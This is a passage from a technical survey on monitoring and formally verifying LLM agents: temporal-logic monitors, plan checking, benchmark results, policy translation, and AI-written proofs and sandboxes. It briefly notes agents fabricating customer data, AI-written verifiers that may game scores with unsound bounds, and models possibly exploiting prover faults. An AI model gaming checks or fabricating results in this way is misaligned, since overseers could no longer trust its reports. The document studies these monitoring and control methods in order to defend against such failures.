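A standard procedure turns such a formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads the calls. This rule needs two states. The automaton starts in Open, where every call is allowed. Reading a confidential record moves it to Restricted, where it stays, and where outside email is forbidden. (A textbook automaton has a third state for runs that have already broken the rule. A monitor doesn't need it, because it blocks the offending call.)

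| Step | Permitted run | State | Forbidden run | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | email a client | Open | read the calendar | Open |
| 2 | read a salary record | Restricted | read a salary record | Restricted |
| 3 | email a colleague | Restricted | email a client | the monitor blocks the call |

Suppose an agent emails a client and then looks at a salary record in one run, and does the same two things in the opposite order in another. A program that examines one call at a time would have to treat the two emails alike. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) give four examples of violations that depend on the order of calls, such as a refund issued before the required policy check. Their system, ContrAgent, compiles rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL) into automata and catches all four.

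The monitor for the office rule needs to store only one bit, regardless of the length of the run or the size of the model. However, it must observe every call and have correct labels for "confidential" and "outside".

The rule is harsh, because an agent that reads one record in the morning can't answer a client all day. The employer could let a person approve outside email, written as a:

G(c → (¬e W a))

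This version still needs only two states, and an approval moves the automaton back to Open.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor can enforce a rule if every violation becomes impossible to repair after finitely many steps. Such rules are called safety properties. The forbidden run above breaks the office rule at its third step, and the monitor can block that step.

"Send a confirmation after every refund" is a liveness property, written G(r → F s), where r is a refund and s is a confirmation. Whatever the agent has done so far, it could still send the confirmation later, so no call ever violates the rule and the monitor never blocks anything. ContrAgent keeps a list of such unfinished duties, reminds the agent of them when the session ends, and records a failure if the agent still doesn't complete them. A deadline, such as "within the next three calls", would turn the rule into a safety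 property. If the confirmation was still missing after two calls, the monitor could block any other third call, but it still couldn't make the agent send the confirmation.

The monitor also can't check rules that compare different runs. Suppose the employer requires that outside emails not depend on confidential records. Showing a violation requires two runs, with different records and different emails, and the monitor observes only one. The original office rule is a crude substitute that allows outside emails only before the agent has read any confidential record in that session, when they can't yet depend on one.

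### Checking a plan before it runs

A monitor checks a call only when the agent proposes it, and by then the agent may have no permitted way to finish its task. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent write a plan first, as a flowchart in a small programming language. The system translates the flowchart and the rules into conditions for Dafny's verifier. Dafny tries to prove that, on every path through the flowchart, each call meets the tool's requirements, the agent never gets stuck, and the calls obey every rule.

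One example plan looks up an airline reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The airline's policy also requires a check that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip. At the cancelling step, Dafny can derive that the booking is at most 24 hours old, but the record of earlier calls on that path contains no check for flown segments. The proof fails, and the agent has to revise the plan before changing the reservation.

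Plan checking can also cover some duties that a monitor can't enforce. One of Soteria's rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and Dafny checks that every successful path includes this step. The agent may still depart from its plan, so Soteria also runs a monitor. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look up the permitted next steps in the plan. The proof also assumes that the tools behave as described. This assumption is a small model of the environment, and Soteria aborts the run if a result contradicts it.

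Some developers define an agent's whole workflow in advance, which makes it easier to check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one of AgentProof, a checker for such workflows. Of the 18 workflows AgentProof checked, 55% failed a rule about human approval. It can check workflows with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second, but it can't check a plan that the agent creates during the run.

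### Checking each call

Most systems check tool calls as the agent proposes them. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a language in which each rule consists of a triggering event, conditions, and a response such as blocking the call. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), intervenes while the model is still generating the call. An SMT solver checks the call against the rules, taking earlier calls into account. If the call would break a rule, the system has the model generate another. The paper proves that if a run has obeyed the rules so far, it will still obey them after any call the system allows.

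ContrAgent checks each call against its automata in a fraction of a millisecond. When it blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason and, where possible, a step to take first, such as checking the refund policy.

### Predicting a violation

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) estimates the chance of a violation before it happens. The system sorts situations into a small number of states and uses recorded runs to estimate how often the agent moves between each pair of states. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

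Suppose that, at each step in the state Restricted, the office agent has a 10% chance of trying to send an outside email, a 20% chance of ending the session, and a 70% chance of doing something else. The chance that it tries to send a forbidden email before the session ends is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3

If the operator wants at least a 90% chance of staying safe, the system raises an alert as soon as the agent opens a confidential record. It can then stop the agent or add a warning to the model's prompt.

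Prediction adds little here, since a monitor can block the email without it. It is more useful when blocking would come too late, as with a car that is already too close to a junction to stop. In a driving simulator, at a setting that produced no false alarms, ProbGuard gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning, but only a hundredth of a second in one of the seven scenarios. The software driving the car was not a language model. Wang and Wei learned each chain from only 30 recorded runs, far fewer than their formal accuracy guarantee requires.

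### Test results

The table compares agents with and without each system. Arrows show the change when the system is switched on.

| System | Test | Violations | Tasks completed | Added delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | 50 airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 → 0 | 64% → 88% | $0.32 → $0.80 per task |
| AgentSpec | code-writing agents | over 90% of unsafe runs prevented | – | milliseconds per rule |
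| Agent-C | airline and retail tasks, GPT-5 | rule-abiding runs: 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% | not reported |
| ContrAgent | 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains, Gemini 2.5 Flash | forbidden requests correctly blocked: 32% → 98% | permitted requests: 91% → 90% | 0.135 seconds per task |
| ProbGuard, adding warnings | simulated household tasks, GPT-4o-mini | 65% less unsafe behaviour | 80% of the earlier level | under 50 milliseconds |

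Soteria had zero violations partly by design, because its monitor blocks any call that would break one of the formulas, and the researchers counted violations with the same formulas. Plan checking contributed less. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.4-mini, it cut violations only from 13 to 10, while the full system with the monitor had none. The design does not guarantee that the agent will complete more tasks, so the rise in completed tasks suggests that a checked plan helps the agent complete them.

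Results also depend heavily on who writes the rules and chooses the test. When Soteria's developers ran AgentSpec on the same 50 airline tasks, 7 to 21 violations remained, depending on the model.

ContrAgent's test included two simpler alternatives. One of them, putting the rules in the model's prompt, blocked 94% of forbidden requests but cut success on permitted ones to 64%. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked 45% of forbidden requests, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

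### Translating policies into formulas

Employers write policies in ordinary language, and a small slip in translation can change a rule completely. Here are three attempts at the office rule:

- G(c → G ¬e) is correct.
- c → G ¬e applies only if the agent's very first call reads a confidential record, so it accepts the forbidden run in the table above.
- G(c → X ¬e) forbids outside email only in the call immediately after the reading.

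All three are valid LTL, so a syntax check can't distinguish them. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language used by planning programs. Its output had valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

Results for temporal logic are better but vary widely. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the share of correct formulas from a model with 12 billion parameters from 31.4% to 67.1% by forcing it to follow LTL's grammar and showing it similar examples. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports about 70% accuracy for earlier methods on harder cases and improves on the best previous systems by 5.49% on average. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) cites a 2023 system with over 95% accuracy, trained on 28,000 pairs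 of sentences and formulas. Many of these models are old or small, and current ones probably do better. But the tests compare each answer with a known correct formula, which an employer with a new policy doesn't have.

Developers still check the formulas by hand. For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. When the team audited the results, it still found missing and wrongly encoded rules. ContrAgent translates each formula back into English for a person to review, and also checks whether all the rules can hold together. That check would find rules that contradict each other, but would miss a rule that has the wrong meaning and is consistent with the rest.

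### Deciding what a call means

The office rule ignores what the emails contain. A more useful rule would block only outside emails that contain confidential data, but then a program would have to decide whether an email contains it. If a record states that an employee earns 84,000 a year, a search for "84,000" would miss "a little over eighty thousand". ContrAgent's check for copied data has this limit, since it can match a value but can't track information that the model has reworded.

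A learned classifier can recognise reworded confidential data, but it makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 emails addressed outside the organisation contain confidential data, and the classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It lets 5 leaks through and blocks 198 harmless emails. The proof about the monitor guarantees only that emails the classifier flags do not leave the organisation.

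Even labelling the tools is error-prone. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, sorted tools into types by looking for keywords in their names. The resulting types fully matched hand-made labels for 47 of 54 tools. At first the program also classified some tools for the messaging service Slack as approvals, because "Slack" contains the keyword "ack", short for "acknowledge".

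Much harm comes from the content of messages. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules about risky actions to R-Judge, a collection of 571 recorded agent runs. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe runs and 16.3% of the safe ones. They missed so many unsafe runs mainly because most of those runs involved harmful text, such as bad advice or private information. ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe runs in the same collection, and 97.0% of the runs it flagged were unsafe. Its rules came from R-Judge's list of risks, so it might do worse on harms that nobody has listed.

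### Harm spread over many calls

A rule that limits each refund to $100 allows fifty refunds of $99. A monitor can prevent this by keeping a running total, but only if someone has thought to set a limit on the total.

Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules on STAC, a set of 483 recorded attacks that consist of harmless-looking calls followed by a harmful one. Each rule requires approval before a certain type of action, such as a deletion or a payment. The rules flagged the harmful call in 71.8% of the attacks. The other 136 attacks ended in a type of action that the rules didn't cover, such as a change to a calendar.

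On another benchmark, AgentDojo, the same rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of ordinary runs. Most of the false alarms occurred because none of AgentDojo's 6,899 recorded runs contains an approval, so the rules flagged every payment and every email sent. A more specific rule used the history of the run, flagging a bank transfer only if the payee had not appeared in the account data the agent had already seen. This reduced false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but also reduced detection from 79% to 70%.

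Better recordings of agent runs would allow better tests. In 52.5% of the recorded runs of τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, users approved a change before the agent made it, but the benchmark contains no attacks. None of the three collections that Kekatos and colleagues tested records the time of each call, so nobody can use them to test rules such as one requiring an approval from the last 24 hours.

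### Tasks lost to checking

Blocking an agent's bad calls does not ensure that it completes its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with each model acting as both the agent and the judge of each proposed call. On the retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B intercepted 94% of the calls that broke the rules but completed fewer than 1% of the tasks both correctly and without a violation. Checking also increased the number of tokens the models processed by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

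Dantas and colleagues consider this the most important finding on enforcement, although they rate the evidence as very uncertain. It shows that blocking isn't enough, but not that blocking lowered success, because the same agent with no judge also completed none of the retail tasks without a violation. The model made up data, such as a customer's identity, in 94% of its retail runs. Sah and colleagues suggest catching this with a simple check that rejects any identifier not found in an earlier tool result.

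Other experiments show a clearer loss of task success. In ContrAgent's test, using a second language model to judge every call cut success on permitted requests from 91% to 24%, because the judge blocked too much. When ProbGuard stopped the household agent instead of warning it, unsafe behaviour fell by 93.6% rather than 65%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The systems that lost little or even gained, such as Soteria and Agent-C, gave the agent another way to proceed, but this doesn't always work. In the healthcare part of ContrAgent's test, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after a block, although it was allowed to.

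Some apparent losses are runs that broke a rule while completing the task. Without any checks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64% of the airline tasks, but only 52% without breaking a rule, so a perfect monitor would have to stop some "successful" runs. Other losses come from the rule itself. If a client asks the office agent for a summary of the client's own confidential contract, no plan can satisfy both the client and the rule. A formula also does not show how important a rule is. Xiao and colleagues found that 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful customer-service runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, so strict enforcement would interrupt almost all of them to prevent a minor fault.

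### Several agents

An office agent might read a salary record and pass the figure to a second agent, which emails it to a client. If each agent has its own monitor, neither monitor detects a violation, because the second agent never opened the record. A shared monitor could restrict every agent as soon as one of them reads a confidential record, but that might stop a whole department from answering its clients. A narrower rule tracks each agent's state separately and restricts an agent when it receives a message from a restricted one.

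With ten agents, this rule has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combined states. A monitor can easily track the current state by storing ten bits and updating them after each call or message. But it must see all the messages between the agents and know the order in which they arrived.

Checking plans in advance is much harder because the agents' steps can interleave in many ways. Two agents with ten steps each can act in 184,756 orders, and three agents in about 5.6 trillion. Verifiers can often treat many orders as one, for example when two agents read unrelated files, but they have to check the rest separately if the agents share data. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Of the seven systems whose coverage they compare, only AgentProof handles several agents, and only in part.

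## Using AI to write proofs and verifiers

The monitors, gatekeepers and certificate checkers in the earlier sections are ordinary programs, and methods for proving such programs correct existed before the networks that these programs guard. The obstacle has been the labour needed to write the proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof of the CompCert compiler at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, and the proof of the seL4 kernel at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, so its proof has about 23 lines for each line of code.

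Language models can now do most of this writing. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that the work suits them unusually well because the proof checker rejects any false step a model makes up, and the model has to try again. Kleppmann expected formal verification to become mainstream as a result, and within a year several teams had published proofs far longer than seL4's.

### Fuzz tests as theorems

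Anthropic and the start-up Theorem produced the longest of these proofs, which they announced in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). They started from fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to a software library, and a fuzzer runs it on millions of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether anything goes wrong. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. Each fuzz test already contains a specification, because its author had to decide what counts as going wrong. For a test program t, the theorem is

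for all inputs b under 64 MB: t runs on b and exits normally

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude took a few weeks to prove that 239 test programs, covering 123 libraries, exit normally on every possible input. There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs. A normal exit rules out crashes, failed assertions and memory-safety errors, such as reading beyond the end of a file's data. The proof assistant Rocq checked every proof.

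A small example shows how one argument can cover so many inputs. Suppose a file consists of records, each with a 32-bit length L followed by L bytes of data. The program has read p bytes of a file of n bytes, including the next record's length, and it checks that the record fits by testing whether

p + L ≤ n

In 32-bit arithmetic, a sum that reaches 2³² starts again from 0. If p is 1,000 and L is 4,294,967,295, the program computes 999, accepts the record, and reads far beyond the end of the file. When p is 1,000, a random value of L triggers this fault about once in 4.3 million tries. Good fuzzers also try extreme values on purpose, so they would probably find this fault, but they don't have a similar method for every fault.

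A prover has to show that the record fits whenever the test succeeds. It fails because the sum may have wrapped around, and the step where it fails points to the bug. Changing the test to L ≤ n − p repairs the program, provided that p never exceeds n. This condition is an invariant, meaning that it stays true on every pass through the loop. It holds at the start of the file, and accepting a record that fits preserves it. The length of the proof therefore doesn't depend on how many records the file contains.

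OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates the AI's achievement, because machine-written proofs tend to be wordy and the theorems are weaker. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, whereas most theorems about not crashing would hold even for a decompression library that returned an empty file for every input.

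Some of the project's theorems go further. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several kinds, including round-trip theorems, which state that decoding an encoded file returns the original, and theorems that the code is equivalent to a reference implementation. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows the published standard for its format.

In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of the language. Nobody can prove that such a description matches Python as people use it, so the team compared the interpreter with the standard one on 1.7 million random programs. OpenNET reports that the results agreed for 99.95% of them and that the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

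### One processor, one thread

The theorems are about programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design. Each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory and loads no other code while it runs. OpenNET notes that the proofs do not cover faults caused by multithreading, dynamic linking or malfunctioning hardware. Anthropic also published specifications for some programs that Claude could not prove correct.

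Verifying compiled programs removes the need to trust the compiler, but it ties each proof to one type of processor. For example, many C programs use the type "char" for a single byte. Compilers for Linux normally treat it as a number from 0 to 255 on RISC-V, but from −128 to 127 on the x86 processors in most servers. If a program uses the byte 200 to look up an entry in a table, the RISC-V version reads entry 200, while the x86 version reads entry −56, which lies outside the table. A correct proof about the RISC-V version would not reveal this fault in the x86 version.

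Other teams have since moved to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Zellic and V12 believe is the first published proof of a complete 64-bit x86 program running as a Linux process. The developers combined AI models with expert guidance and aim for a method they can reuse on other programs.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) deals with code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design used in most phones. Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the library that implements the Signal messaging protocol, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys still can't decrypt earlier messages. The proof covers the library's unmodified code, whereas proofs about cryptographic protocols usually cover a simplified description of the protocol.

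### The code around a model

A trained network depends on a lot of conventional code, including the code that trains it, runs it for users, and limits what an agent can reach. Proving properties of each kind of code is now more realistic.

Containment is probably the most useful application for safety. An isolation theorem for a sandbox applies to every program that could run inside it, including any program a language model might write there, however large the model is. Theorem has proved isolation properties for an agent sandbox built on xv6, a small operating-system kernel used for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6 itself, down to the bytes of the compiled kernel. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, for a kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work found 11 bugs in the kernel, some of which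 could crash it.

The kernels on real AI servers are much larger than xv6. Linux has tens of millions of lines. At xv6's rate of 240 lines of proof per line of code, 30 million lines would need about 7 billion lines of proof, 40 times as many as in the Anthropic project. The rate would probably rise, because more parts of a large kernel interact. A small verified kernel dedicated to running agents may therefore be a better use of effort than a proof about Linux.

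A sandbox also blocks only the actions it forbids. If the office agent from the previous section is allowed to send email, it can put a salary in a message without escaping the sandbox. Enforcing the rules about its calls still requires a monitor, though engineers can prove that the monitor's code enforces them and that no call bypasses it.

The company SF-Tensor is writing a formal description of PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's graphics processors, to prove that the small programs that do a network's arithmetic are correct. Such proofs could help with the rounding problem by establishing the exact order in which the machine adds numbers.

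A proof about training code is less useful. It could show that the program computes the stated loss and updates the weights correctly, which would rule out some expensive mistakes. But a correct training program will still produce a bad pedestrian detector if the photographs it is given are mislabelled.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth among the ten most important areas. The agenda describes the aim as mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without permission. It ranks permission systems for agents third and secure code generation fifth. Proofs that are easy to produce would help with both.

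Several people who wrote the agenda come from RAND, a research institute, and RAND's outside reviewers checked the agenda for bias. Another contributor co-founded a start-up that sells monitoring tools for agents and could gain from the recommendation. The agenda's ranking measures importance, whereas the projects of autumn 2026 mainly changed the cost.

### Whether cheap proofs reach the weights

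All these projects concern code that a person or an AI wrote for a purpose. The main argument against expecting the same progress on trained networks is that written code works for reasons a prover can state as invariants. In the file example, the program is safe because p never exceeds n. Training keeps whatever weights give good outputs, so there may be no comparably short fact about a network for a prover to find.

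The Anthropic project averaged about 33 lines of proof per machine instruction. At 33 lines per parameter, a proof about an ACAS Xu network would have 440,000 lines, which is feasible. A language model with 27 billion parameters would need about 900 billion lines, or 5,000 times as many as the whole Anthropic project. Even this estimate assumes that proof length grows in proportion to size. That is plausible for code, because programmers divide it into functions, and a prover can reuse one theorem about a function wherever the program calls it. It is less plausible for neural networks, because a neuron has no such separate role, and the useful facts about one layer depend on all the weights before it.

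Verifying linear properties of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, so if NP and co-NP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, every proof system lacks short proofs for some true properties. A more capable prover would not help in those cases. But nobody knows how many trained networks are among them.

Optimists reply that AI may find structure that people have missed. The small network from the section on proving properties offers a simple example. It computes

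y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the verifiers there needed case splits or well-chosen extra constraints to show that y is at most 2. A shorter proof uses the fact that each ReLU is a convex function of the inputs, which means that its graph only ever bends upwards. A sum of convex functions is convex, and a convex function on a square is largest at one of the corners. The four corners give 2, 2, 0 and 0, so y is at most 2.

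The same four runs would be enough for a network with 10,000 neurons in its one hidden layer, as long as every weight leading to the output was positive. Those neurons could divide the square into about 50 million regions, and the proof would not have to visit any of them. But trained networks use negative weights too, and a single one can break the argument. For x between −1 and 1, the network

y = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x)

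is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. An AI system would have to find other regularities, and it may find that a given network has none.

An AI system could guess freely at such regularities and leave the checking to a small trusted program, as with the learned barrier functions described earlier. This is worth trying because people have examined only a few networks closely enough to know what they contain.

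Attempts to verify properties of trained weights have so far been small in scope. Compact proofs covered transformers that find the largest of a few numbers, and Somani's 2026 solver checks covered circuits on a finite list of inputs. Nobody has yet published a proof about a large model's weights that is comparable to the proofs about code.

An AI system can also avoid the need to verify a network's weights by writing a conventional program to replace the network, with a proof that the program meets its specification. That could work for a controller whose inputs are speeds and distances. It doesn't help with tasks like recognising pedestrians, which have no formal specification.

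### Vibecheck

AI can also write the tools that analyse networks, and building a competitive verifier no longer takes a research group several years. Vibecheck's developers built the verifier in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It came second in the main track of the 2026 competition, only 56 instances behind α,β-CROWN, which researchers have improved over many years. The leading methods and much of the code behind them are public, which probably made Vibecheck easier to build.

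A good competition score is not enough reason to trust an AI-written verifier, because the competition misses a false proof when no other tool finds a counterexample. An assistant asked to raise a verifier's score can write a faster method for computing bounds, or one that occasionally gives bounds that are too tight, and either may raise the score. People make such mistakes too, as the faulty library in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT showed, but AI can now produce verifiers faster than specialists can read them.

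The certificates described in the previous sections can avoid this problem if the program that checks them is correct. AI agents have already verified an operating-system kernel, and a certificate checker is much easier to prove correct.

### What people still have to read

When AI writes the proof and a checker confirms it, people can concentrate on the statement being proved. In AlphaProof Code, people guide an agent that writes the specifications. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if it matches the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 130 hours to read the specifications and descriptions, and 32,500 hours, or about 16 working years, to read the proofs.

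*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes having agents work on verifying parts of a compression library while people controlled the specifications and the model of the program's data. The agents worked on one function over 1,595 sessions.

Reviewing a specification is hard. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is enthusiastic about verification but says that a claim that a system has been formally verified inspires little confidence. A bug report is easy to confirm because anyone can reproduce the failure it describes. A proof is harder to confirm because it makes a claim about every case, and a mistake in the definitions, the model of the system or the prover can invalidate it.

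Errors in the definitions can look harmless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. A model had to formalise the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement became vacuously true and a proof assistant would accept a proof of it. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but they also cite independent measurements. In one, 89.5% of the graduate-level statements an agent wrote in Lean compiled, but only 60.5% had the right meaning.

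The model of the system can be wrong as well. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it gave essentially the textbook version of the protocol. The description passed every check but matched little of etcd's code. An AI-written description of another system, ZooKeeper, used a set to store the votes that servers send each other. If a server changed its vote from A to B, the set would contain both votes, whereas the real program overwrites the first. Across leading AI models, descriptions of this kind scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

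Proofs about compiled programs avoid this problem because nobody has to rewrite the program in another language. They still need a description of the processor and the operating system, and the xv6 team found a bug in the RISC-V description that its proofs relied on.

Software around the proof can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib written in Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The proof did not cover the runtime, as a theorem about the complete binary would have had to. Keles reports that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether a language model has exploited a fault in Lean's core, which checks proofs, and that they use a separate tool to check the proofs.

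AI-assisted verification can still be useful despite these problems. Tolmach and Klaus describe how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real whether or not the formal model was accurate in every detail, but a claim that no bugs remain would require an accurate model.

Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved. For example, "Claude verified 123 libraries" would become "Claude proved that 239 test programs for 123 libraries, some of them after repairs, do not crash on inputs under 64 MB in a model of single-threaded Linux on RISC-V". CompCert and seL4 also had bugs, but such projects were rare then, and other researchers reviewed them closely and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the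 amount of verified software by a thousand, far more than those reviewers can handle.
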